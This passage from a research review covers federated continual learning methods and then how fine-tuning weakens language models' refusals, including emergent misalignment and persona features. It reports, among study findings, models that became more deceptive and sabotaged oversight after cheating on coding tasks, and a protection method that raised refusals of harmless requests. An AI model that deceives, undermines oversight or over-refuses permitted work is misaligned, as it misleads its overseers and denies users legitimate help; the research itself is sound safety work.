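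The temporal retention of zero doesn't show that the averaged models had also lost the first task, because it was measured on each client's model after local training. Given the timetable, severe forgetting is expected in those models for any task order.

Dai and colleagues tested the averaged model with staggered tasks. They gave each client exactly 500 images per 20 rounds, so different clients could be working on different tasks at the same time. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, plain averaging reached 16.2% instead of 8.8% when choosing among all classes, and 59.0% instead of 47.7% when told the task. Perfect knowledge of one task could not give 16.2%, so the model must have retained something from at least two. Dai and colleagues suggest that each round contained more varied data, an explanation based on the timetable. However, they staggered the tasks without reversing their order, and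 some clients may simply have been training on earlier classes near the end.

*Addressing Client Drift in Federated Continual Learning with Adaptive Optimization* (Venkatesha, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence against giving clients different task orders. Five clients trained on ten CIFAR-100 tasks for 300 rounds, either in a common order, in separate random orders, or with a new random task for each client every round. Drawing a new task every round worked best, at 82.8%. Separate orders reached 77.6% with plain averaging and did worse than a common order on most tasks, and accuracy on a task could drop sharply when clients changed tasks.

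But their model had separate weights for each task on top of a frozen pretrained network, so training on B couldn't overwrite the weights for A. With a common order, all five clients trained a task's weights together and then stopped changing them. With separate orders, the clients' turns on a task were spread over an average of about four of the ten phases. The last client to reach a task often trained that task's weights alone for 30 rounds, on a fifth of the images, and overwrote what the others had contributed. This is a drawback of different orders, but the design rules out the interference between tasks that different orders could reduce.

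*Fed-CPrompt* (Bagwe, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results for three methods that also freeze most of the model and learn a small set of added inputs, called a prompt, for each task. The table shows how the results changed when tasks reached the clients at different times instead of together.

| Method | Accuracy, random data | Forgetting, random data | Accuracy, skewed labels | Forgetting, skewed labels |
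|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-DualP | 76.0 → 70.3 | 9.8 → 17.4 | 46.3 → 46.8 | 13.2 → 3.9 |
| Fed-CODAP | 77.3 → 73.6 | 6.4 → 10.9 | 54.8 → 50.8 | 11.6 → 8.1 |
| Fed-CPrompt | 79.4 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 9.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 | 9.2 → 10.6 |

On random data, staggered tasks harmed all three methods. On skewed data, two of them forgot less, but only one became more accurate, by half a point. Fed-CODAP forgot less but was also less accurate, perhaps because it had learned less.

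These results may differ because having clients train on each task at different times helps when tasks compete for the same weights, as in Dai and colleagues' plain averaging, but lowers accuracy when each task has its own weights and benefits from many clients training it at once. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A direct test would compare clients that follow the same task order with clients that follow exactly opposite orders, in a model whose tasks share all their weights.

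### One client changes task and four do not

In *Federated Learning and catastrophic forgetting in pervasive computing*, Usmanova, Portet and colleagues (2022) studied a client that switches to a new task while the other clients keep training on its old one. The model recognized six activities from the motion sensors of a phone worn at the waist: walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing and lying. Client 1 trained on walking upstairs for four rounds and then on walking downstairs for four more. Each round was ten passes over 120 new examples, or about 40 gradient steps.

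For comparison, the same client first learned alone, starting from a network that had already learned the activities. Once it began training on walking upstairs, it could barely recognize walking, walking downstairs, sitting and standing. When it switched to walking downstairs, it immediately forgot walking upstairs. The only activity it didn't forget was lying, which the network's features separate clearly from all the others.

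In the federated version, four other clients trained on all six activities in every round. Usmanova and colleagues represented them with a single model that had four fifths of the weight in the average. Client 1 could now recognize sitting, standing and lying well, although it had no examples of them. It still forgot walking downstairs while training on walking upstairs, and forgot walking upstairs after the switch. The average it received each round included training on both, but 40 local steps were enough to erase the one it wasn't training on. The three kinds of walking look similar to the network, so training it to output "downstairs" directly changes its outputs for the other two.

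Harm also spread in the other direction. On the three kinds of walking, the shared model was about half as accurate as the model representing the other four clients, even though client 1 had a fifth of the weight. Averaging can therefore reduce accuracy on an old task even when most clients are still training on it, a possibility the simple timetable leaves out. However, Usmanova and colleagues chose a scenario that strongly favours forgetting, and merging four clients into one removed any benefit from averaging their separate errors.

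### Forgetting within a round

Clients forget even when their data never changes. Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning*, compare the shared model $w_{t-1}$ that client $i$ receives with the model $w_t^i$ that it has after local training, testing both on another client's data:

$$F_{ki}=\text{Acc}_k(w_{t-1})-\text{Acc}_k(w_t^i)$$

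Here $\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy on client $k$'s data. This measures client drift by its effect on behaviour instead of by distance between weights.

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, explains much of this forgetting. The network gives every class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a class that isn't the right answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score equals the probability $p_c$ that the network gives it. This is always positive, so gradient descent pushes the score down. If a client has no pictures of horses, every step pushes the score for "horse" down.

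Legate and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with strongly skewed labels and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. At round 1,200, local training still greatly reduced accuracy on other clients' data. In some cases accuracy collapsed, particularly between clients with no classes in common. The shared model's final accuracy fell sharply when clients took more than 21 local steps per round.

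Changing the loss so that it no longer pushed down absent classes substantially reduced forgetting within rounds. The best final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 83.6% to 85.8%, apparently because averaging had already repaired most of the damage. On CIFAR-100, where only two clients took part in each round, the same change raised accuracy from 50.0% to 58.1%. The gain may be larger because, with fewer participants, more classes have no client to restore them, although the datasets also differ in other ways. When clients' data is fixed, missing classes come back the next time their clients take part, but in a task sequence they may never return.

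### When the right answers change over time

All these measures assume that old answers remain correct. Hamedi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2025), in *Federated Continual Learning*, describe a system that predicts household energy use in several regions. Its inputs vary with climate, while the energy use that goes with the same inputs varies with daily routines. Routines can also change within one household. If its occupants start working from home, a model that keeps its old prediction for Tuesday at noon will be wrong.

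The usual forgetting score counts corrected answers as losses. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, and the right answers to 20 of them then change. A model that learns the new answers and keeps the other 80 scores 80% on the original test, so it appears to have forgotten 20 answers. A model that changes nothing shows no forgetting, even though 20 of its answers are now wrong. Yang and colleagues' formal definition of forgetting has the same problem, because it compares the new shared model's predictions with those of an earlier one. Relabelling the old test with the current answers would separate real losses from corrections.

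Clients may also meet the change at different times. Suppose ten clients have equally curved losses in a single weight, and the best value of that weight changes from 0 to 1. When three clients have switched, the average settles at 0.3, which is too low for those three and too high for the other seven. The mechanism that preserved task A in the timetable now delays the move to the new value, because the clients that have not switched keep pulling the average toward 0. Methods that protect old knowledge can add to the delay, for example by replaying stored examples with outdated labels.

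Some changes reverse, so it is worth keeping what the model learned before them. For example, evening energy use differs between winter and summer, but one model can learn both patterns if its inputs include the outdoor temperature. Without an input that distinguishes the seasons, the correct prediction for the same inputs differs between winter and summer, and the model has to relearn it each season.

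Experiments on federated continual learning rarely test this. *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* notes that nearly all of them use classification, and adding new classes doesn't change the label of an old picture. Rotating handwritten digits, another common way to create new tasks, also leaves labels unchanged unless the rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

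## Methods for federated continual learning

The simplest approach is to have every client run a method that already reduces forgetting on a single machine, then average the resulting models. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher information on old tasks. *Federated Orthogonal Training* (Bakman, Ezzeldin et al., 2023) tested this with 50 clients and ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and found that adding EWC to plain averaging changed final accuracy by at most 0.01 points on both random and skewed data splits. One likely reason is that each client measures importance only on its own data, so averaging can still change weights that other clients' old tasks need.

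### Separate weights for each task

Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer*, introduced FedWeIT, which gives each task some weights of its own. For its task $t$, client $c$ uses the weights

$$\theta_c^{(t)} = B_c^{(t)}\odot m_c^{(t)} + A_c^{(t)} + \sum_{i\ne c}\sum_{j<t}\alpha_{i,j}^{(t)}A_i^{(j)}$$

The base weights $B$ start from the server's average, and the mask $m$ selects the parts that the task needs. $A$ holds the task's own weights, most of which are zero. The last term adds other clients' task weights from earlier tasks, each multiplied by a number $\alpha$. The client learns $\alpha$ by minimizing its loss on the current task, so unhelpful tasks should get small values. In one test, a CIFAR-100 task drew mostly on other CIFAR-100 tasks with different classes, although the client had no information about where the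 weights came from.

Changing $B$ for a new task would also change the old tasks' models. FedWeIT therefore adds a penalty for each old task $i$,

$$\lambda_2\,\big\|\Delta B\odot m^{(i)}+\Delta A^{(i)}\big\|^2$$

which is zero if the old task's own weights exactly offset the change in the base. If a base weight rises by 0.3 and the old task's mask passes it in full, the matching entry of $A^{(i)}$ has to fall by 0.3.

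Yoon and colleagues ran tests with five clients on two benchmarks. One divided eight image datasets into 50 tasks of five classes each. In the other, each client received ten of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, with overlaps between clients. APD is an earlier single-machine method that also separates shared weights from task weights.

| Method | Accuracy, eight datasets | Forgetting (points) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting (points) |
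|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, no communication | 74.2% | 10 | 44.3% | 13 |
| APD, no communication | 81.4% | 2 | 50.8% | 2 |
| FedProx | 68.0% | 17 | 39.0% | 13 |
| SCAFFOLD | 30.8% | 11 | 22.8% | 9 |
| FedProx with APD | 81.2% | 1 | 52.2% | 2 |
| FedWeIT | 84.1% | 0 | 55.2% | 1 |
| A separate model for every task | 85.8% | – | 57.2% | – |

FedWeIT beat FedProx by 16 points on each benchmark, but APD beat FedProx by 12 or 13 points without any communication between clients. Selecting from other clients' weights added about 3 to 4 points, while averaging all the weights with FedProx did worse than EWC on isolated clients. SCAFFOLD did worst. Its corrections steer each client toward the average direction of all clients, which were learning unrelated tasks here.

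Communication helped more with 100 clients and 1,000 tasks in total, probably because each client had fewer images and so more to gain from the others. FedWeIT reached 39.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.1% for FedProx and 33.0% for separate models.

FedWeIT produces a separate model for each client and task rather than one shared model. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2022) left it out of their comparisons in *Continual Federated Learning Based on Knowledge Distillation* because they aimed to improve the shared model.

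### Stored and generated examples

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training data for new ones. It works less well when the examples are spread across clients. In a test by Bakman and colleagues on CIFAR-100, storing 100 images on one machine reduced forgetting by 2.7 points, but storing 125 across federated clients reduced it by only 0.5 points. They attribute the gap to each client storing examples of only its own old data. The difference is small, though, and comes from a single comparison.

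Replay can help even with a tiny memory. With 50 stored images across 50 clients, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 49.2% on 20 tasks with skewed data from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class image dataset. But it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on skewed CIFAR-100 tasks. These results provide little evidence about larger memories, which would be the natural choice wherever storage and the law allow them.

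Keeping old examples on the client doesn't share them, but it can still break rules that require data to be deleted after a certain time. *Better Generative Replay for Continual Federated Learning* (Qi, Zhao and Li, 2023) cites such retention rules and limited storage as reasons to train a generator that produces imitations of old examples. The straightforward version failed in federated training, so the paper introduces an improved method, FedCIL.

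Bakman and colleagues object that a generator adds a lot of computation and traffic, and that a server holding one could imitate clients' private data. Deleting the original data protects privacy less when the imitations are more accurate. In their tests, FedCIL beat plain averaging on Mini-ImageNet but did worse on CIFAR-100. They had adapted FedCIL from a harder setting, in which the model has to choose among all classes, so the comparison may not be fair to it.

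### Distillation on unlabelled data

The method of Ma and colleagues, CFeD, preserves the old model's outputs on unlabelled public data, called surrogate data. Before a new task begins, the model from the last task predicts class probabilities for each surrogate example. The total loss for a new task is then

$$\text{loss on the new task}+0.1\times\text{distillation loss}$$

where the second term measures how far the new model's predictions on the surrogate data are from the old model's. CFeD softens both sets of predictions by taking square roots and rescaling, so probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. This gives more influence to the classes that the old model thought less likely.

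CFeD assigns some clients to learn the new task and others only to review the old ones on surrogate data. This should protect old tasks in much the same way as having clients learn tasks in opposite orders. The server also trains the averaged model on its own surrogate data to match the clients' models and the previous shared model.

Ma and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and most of their sequences had two or three tasks. The surrogate data were social-media posts for the Chinese news articles and Caltech-256 photographs for the CIFAR pictures. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks learned.

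| Task sequence | Plain averaging | CFeD | Plain averaging, told the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, changing inputs, first sequence | 86.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| News, changing inputs, second sequence | 92.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| News, new categories, first sequence | 48.3% | 85.8% | 96.3% |
| News, new categories, second sequence | 32.6% | 83.8% | 96.1% |
| Pictures, new classes, first sequence | 32.5% | 40.5% | 57.0% |
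| Pictures, new classes, second sequence | 29.3% | 32.3% | 60.4% |

CFeD recovered most of the lost accuracy on news but little of it on images. The surrogate data may be one reason. Social-media posts share much of their vocabulary with news, while Caltech-256 may not resemble the small CIFAR images closely enough. Bakman and colleagues note that suitable public data may be unavailable, particularly when developers use federated learning because they lack a representative central dataset.

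According to *Data-Free Continual Learning of Server Models in Model-Heterogeneous Cloud-Device Collaboration* (2025), most federated distillation methods still depend too much on a fixed public dataset close to the target domain, and existing generators that could replace such data don't account for knowledge that keeps changing.

Distillation can also use more than one old model. *Federated Continual Learning for Edge-AI* (2024), a survey, describes an extension of Usmanova and colleagues' work on activity recognition in which each client learns from both its own past model and the server's. In *Asynchronous Federated Continual Segmentation with Evolving Clients and Label Spaces* (2025), the server keeps an archive of clients' models and distils from them, giving more weight to the reliable ones. Clients then don't have to synchronize every round.

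### Updates in directions that old tasks use little

Federated Orthogonal Training protects old tasks by restricting how the weights can change. A layer with weights $W$ turns its inputs $X$ into $WX$, before any nonlinear step. If a later update $\Delta W$ satisfies

$$\Delta W X_{\text{old}}=0$$

in every layer, the network's outputs on the old data don't change. With plenty of old data, however, the inputs usually extend in every direction, and only $\Delta W=0$ would meet the condition. Bakman and colleagues therefore apply it only to the main directions of the old inputs. If the columns of $O$ are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the server replaces the clients' average update by

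$$\Delta W-\Delta W\,OO^T$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs that were always equal in the old task, so all the old data lie along the direction $(1,1)$. An update of $(3,1)$ would change the output for the old input $(1,1)$ by 4. Removing the part along $(1,1)$ leaves $(1,-1)$, which doesn't change that output. A new-task input of $(1,0)$ now changes its output by 1 instead of 3, so removing that part also slows learning on the new task.

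The server has to find these directions without access to the clients' data. After each task, every client runs its examples through the network, multiplies each layer's inputs by random numbers and adds up the results. The clients encrypt these sums so that the server can recover only their total, from which it can estimate the main directions of the pooled inputs.

Bakman and colleagues ran their tests on 10 CIFAR-100 tasks and 20 Mini-ImageNet tasks, with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. When the data was skewed, each client had at most two classes per task. The table gives final accuracy, with forgetting in brackets, measured in percentage points.

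| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, skewed | Mini-ImageNet, random | Mini-ImageNet, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.1% (13.6) | 62.6% (10.5) | 50.4% (33.1) | 41.0% (32.9) |
| Stored examples | 65.4% (11.7) | 58.6% (14.8) | 55.3% (27.8) | 49.2% (24.4) |
| Projection by each client | 59.4% (18.1) | 34.2% (34.6) | 50.3% (30.0) | 29.6% (40.7) |
| Federated Orthogonal Training | 71.9% (0.9) | 66.3% (0.6) | 69.1% (0.2) | 62.1% (0.2) |
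| A separate model for every task | 67.8% | 61.9% | 67.6% | 58.7% |

The server does the projecting because an update that is harmless to one client's old classes can interfere with another's. In the third row, each client avoided only the directions associated with its own old data, and results on skewed data were far worse than with no protection. The full method beat separate models, so later tasks must have benefited from features learned earlier. On two other benchmarks with random data, it beat the best alternative by less than a point.

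Its main setting determines how much of the variation in old inputs to protect. On skewed CIFAR-100 tasks, the highest value tested, 0.96, eliminated forgetting but gave the lowest final accuracy, 61.4%. The lowest value, 0.80, allowed 2.2 points of forgetting and gave 67.7%. The highest value left the network too few free directions for new tasks, so accuracy on the last task was only 64.5%, compared with 76.2% at the lowest value.

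### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

Researchers tested these federated methods between 2020 and 2023, mostly on small image and text classifiers. For language models, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, tried a much simpler remedy with a single learner. They keep the weights $\theta_o$ from the end of the last task and, at intervals during training on the next one, set

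$$\theta\leftarrow\tfrac12\theta_o+\tfrac12\theta$$

then continue training from there. They show that averaging after every step would be equivalent to a penalty on the squared distance from $\theta_o$, with a suitable choice of step size. FedProx's similar penalty gives old tasks little lasting protection, because the shared model it pulls clients toward is itself moving toward the new task.

Three language models were trained on mathematics and then on law. Each pair below gives the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, followed by the mean score on three legal tests.

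| Training on law | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Pythia, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 42 / 36 | 60 / 38 | 38 / 51 |
| Without protection | 0 / 81 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 77 |
| One average at the end | 0 / 70 | 1 / 87 | 5 / 70 |
| Four averages | 46 / 54 | 35 / 87 | 31 / 68 |
| Replay, 10% mathematics | 49 / 52 | 51 / 89 | 33 / 73 |

Four averages preserved much of the mathematical ability without storing old data, though replay preserved more in every case. Llama's low legal score comes mostly from one test on terms of service, where replay did just as badly.

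Frequent averaging keeps the model closer to the old one, but this only partly explains its results. After four averages, Pythia's distance from its mathematics checkpoint was 24. A single final average with three quarters of the weight on the old checkpoint gives a similar distance, about 23, but scored only 27 on mathematics and 59 on law. Continuing to train from an averaged model apparently produces weights that suit both subjects better than those on the straight line between the two models.

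The same method can also preserve an old skill by keeping the model from learning a new one. When Pythia's training moved from mathematics to programming, four averages kept its mathematics score at 35%, but it solved only 3.8% of the programming problems, compared with 7.4% for the original model and 13% after plain training. Training on both subjects together gave 35% in mathematics and 13% in programming, so the model was able to learn both.

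A federated server could easily do the same by mixing the shared model from the end of the last task into each new average, which would be like adding a client whose weights never change. Kleiman and colleagues' experiments make the idea plausible, but they don't include averaging across clients, which already dilutes what each client has learned. A single old checkpoint also works poorly when clients learn tasks in different orders, because the shared model may never be good at all the old tasks at once.

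### Costs

| Method | Extra storage | Extra traffic | Needs to know the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedWeIT | About 25% of the model with 5 clients, 230% with 100 | None in the tests | In training and in use |
| Stored examples | Old data on each client | None | Not necessarily |
| CFeD | Surrogate data on clients and server | None | In training |
| Federated Orthogonal Training | None on clients | One upload per task, 17–25% of the model | In training and in use |
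| Checkpoint averaging | One old copy of the model | None | In training |

With five clients, FedWeIT cut uploads by 70% and downloads by about 12%, because most of the values it sends are zero. If the server sent every client's task-specific weights, downloads would grow with the number of clients. These weights amount to about 3% of the model for each task, so sending those of 1,000 clients would take as much traffic as sending 30 full models, compared with 20 for the ordinary rounds of one task. Yoon and colleagues therefore send each client a random sample of them.

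### Unlabelled, overlapping and conflicting tasks

The evaluations of FedWeIT and Federated Orthogonal Training supplied the task identity of each test image, which a deployed model may not have. In Ma and colleagues' image experiments, this information raised the accuracy of plain averaging by 24 and 31 points, while CFeD, which does not use it, raised accuracy by 8 and 3. Accuracies from the three papers are therefore not comparable. If a system with separate weights for each task has to guess the task, every wrong guess also selects the wrong weights.

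Federated Orthogonal Training also needs the whole federation to finish one task before the next begins. Its accuracy hardly changed when each client saw only 60% of the tasks, but the tasks still arrived one at a time, so the test doesn't cover clients that learn the same tasks in different orders. FedWeIT was designed for clients with unrelated task sequences, and it did almost as well when clients changed tasks at different times.

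Long task sequences cause different problems for each method. FedWeIT stores more weights with every task. Federated Orthogonal Training uses up free directions, and by the end of training it had reserved between 33% and 90% of the layers' input space, depending on the benchmark and the split. CFeD uses each model to teach the next, so errors could build up over sequences much longer than the two or three tasks in most of its tests.

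All these experiments also treat the old answers as still correct. Suppose the best value of a weight changes from 0 to 1 while the inputs stay the same. An exact projection keeps the weight at 0 because it removes the update that would correct the old answer. Checkpoint averaging leaves the weight at 0.5 or less. Distillation is more flexible. If a surrogate example matches a new training example but the old model gives it a different label, the new answer still gets about 91% of the probability with a distillation weight of 0.1. Stored examples can be relabelled if someone knows the answer has changed.

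When two clients need different answers to the same input, FedWeIT can keep both answers in separate task weights, so even a permanent disagreement need not reduce either client's performance. As with routing between specialist models, the model needs information beyond the input to determine which answer applies.

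## How further training changes a language model's trained values

The methods in the previous section protect accuracy on old tasks. Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and express stable preferences, and later training can change these values without anyone intending it. Whether separately trained copies develop different values depends first on how further training affects a single copy.

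### Measuring trained values

Researchers usually test refusal by sending a model a list of harmful requests and measuring the share it fulfils. They call this share the attack success rate, even when the requests are plain questions without any tricks. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 520 requests from the AdvBench benchmark and had a second model, Llama Guard, judge the answers. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so the rate means little without a check that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

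Bach and colleagues tested honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. However, a model may give a wrong answer out of ignorance, and answering correctly doesn't show that it would tell the truth when a lie would get it a better score.

Researchers measure a model's stated preferences by asking open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used 44 such prompts and a grader that checked for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. These questions can miss misbehaviour in a model's actions. After training that involved cheating on real coding tasks, the models gave no broadly misaligned answers, but they became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more.

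### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters on one of three ordinary tasks and measured the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests. In a second version of the experiment, a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers.

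| Later training | Examples | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 5,000 | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5,000 | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Python programming | 10,000 | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Refusals also weakened in Mistral, another model with 7 billion parameters, after harmless training on the same tasks. Alssum and colleagues report its rate after arithmetic training as 83.7%, but they don't say whether the data behind that figure was clean. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found more harmful answers in several of 11 categories after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, while harmful data raised harmfulness in nearly all 11.

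Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as forgetting, with refusal as the first task and arithmetic as the second. The arithmetic data neither reinforces refusals nor contradicts them, so the two tasks are compatible. The harmful examples do conflict with the first task, because they train the model to answer requests it had learned to refuse.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a more general change than a loss of refusals, after which a model still does harm only when someone asks for it.

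Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code by itself therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

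Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields caused no misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model received only scores for its own answers, and rewarded incorrect ones. Scores carry much less information than written examples, so the researchers suggest that training draws on something the model already represents.

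A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on a misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, but it showed no general malice until it was trained on bad advice. Losing refusals and becoming malicious are therefore different changes, and neither is evidence of the other.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one responded to morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

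In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to give bad answers as the assistant, not just trained on text about bad characters.

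Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers can change a model's behaviour broadly. The first is that the model treats competent bad answers as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, which affects everything it writes. The second is that the broad change is a by-product of optimization, because some of the directions that serve the narrow task also control unrelated behaviour. He extracted a set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

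That result supports the first explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the same intervention also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues' control also didn't work as expected on this model, where the difference in intention showed up only in the gradients. Insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

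*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuned model may shift toward a darker character and also become worse at keeping different characters apart. The model's state before fine-tuning matters under either account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied between questions and that activations recorded before the narrow training partly predicted alignment scores afterward.

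Local training can therefore change a model's general dispositions, but the clearest cases involve training on bad answers, and ordinary specialization in medicine or law didn't have this effect. Training on different kinds of bad answers also seems to change models in similar ways. Nadaf found that models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice shared an internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for his baseline. Copies changed in this way would have moved away from their original values, but not necessarily from each other.

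In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on only about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, however, harmless training damaged a different disposition.

### Protecting refusals during one later task

Alssum and colleagues tested several continual-learning methods on their LLaMA-2 model. The best was dark experience replay (DER), which stores harmful prompts $x$ along with the raw output scores $z$ that the safe model gave on them. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the current model's scores. The loss is then

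$$\text{loss on the new task}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2$$

where the average runs over the stored examples. Another method, A-GEM, uses stored examples only to correct the direction of each step. If the task gradient $g$ and the safety gradient $g_s$ point in partly opposite directions, so that $g^Tg_s<0$, it replaces $g$ by

$$g-\frac{g^Tg_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

With $g=(3,-2)$ and $g_s=(0,1)$, the result is $(3,0)$. The model can still learn along the first weight, but the step no longer raises the safety loss along the second.

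Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes to the model's final hidden state on the new task's inputs and stores no safety examples. EWC penalizes changes to important weights. The table gives attack success on clean data, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | Arithmetic | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
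| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

Replay and projection kept nearly all the refusals, though the model learned the new skill slightly less well. This confirms that a model can both refuse and do arithmetic. DER needed only 250 examples for every 5,000 from the new task.

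When a tenth of the new data was harmful, attack success rose to 1.7–5.9% with DER and 6.8–16.6% with A-GEM. With 30% harmful data, DER still held attack success on the arithmetic model to 4.8%. Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's weakness to the conflict between the two objectives. They also write that projection formally ensures the loss on stored examples doesn't rise, but this holds only for very small steps.

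LwF appeared as safe with 10% harmful data as with clean data, but its attack rate rose to 55.6% with 20%. The published results for clean and 10% harmful data have identical values for all three attack rates and two of the three task scores. This suggests a copying error, so LwF's robustness at 10% is uncertain.

DER also made the model more cautious. In the arithmetic test with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without protection. An attack success rate near zero can therefore come with some overcorrection.

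Goel and colleagues vary the strength of the protection instead. A critic estimates how risky each batch is, and the loss becomes

$$(1-\beta_t)\times\text{task loss}+\beta_t\times\text{KL distance from the safe model}$$

with a larger $\beta_t$ for riskier batches. One version of the critic reads the model's activations before it writes anything. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, five models had attack success rates of about 97% without protection and between 1.7% and 9.1% with this method. A simpler constrained method gave 4.3% to 14%, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on adapting the penalty.

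Gradient projection can also be used to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes from each safety update the part that would harm those abilities. The method's gains therefore aren't evidence that safety survives training on later tasks.

### Four tasks in a row

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They wanted to preserve the models' safety training without stored safety data, so they asked which training examples weaken it.

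Bach and colleagues ranked training examples by the length of the gradient each produces. In a preliminary test on 3,000 general instructions, attack success on Qwen2.5 rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after training on random examples, and to 5.8% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients. Training on the largest-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model before any safety training. They therefore suggest that these examples partly undo the safety training. If so, copies trained on different harmless tasks might all move back toward the same pretrained behaviour.

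Examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, whereas the safe model tended to write long ones. This seems to conflict with Alssum and colleagues' results, in which training on film review classification did the least damage. The discrepancy may be because the review task always uses the same kind of question, so the model can learn to answer it briefly without changing how it answers anything else.

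The full method discards examples with unusually high or low loss and keeps the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. It lengthens training by about 50%. The table gives attack success on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three runs. O-LoRA learns each task in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | LLaMA-3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
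|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

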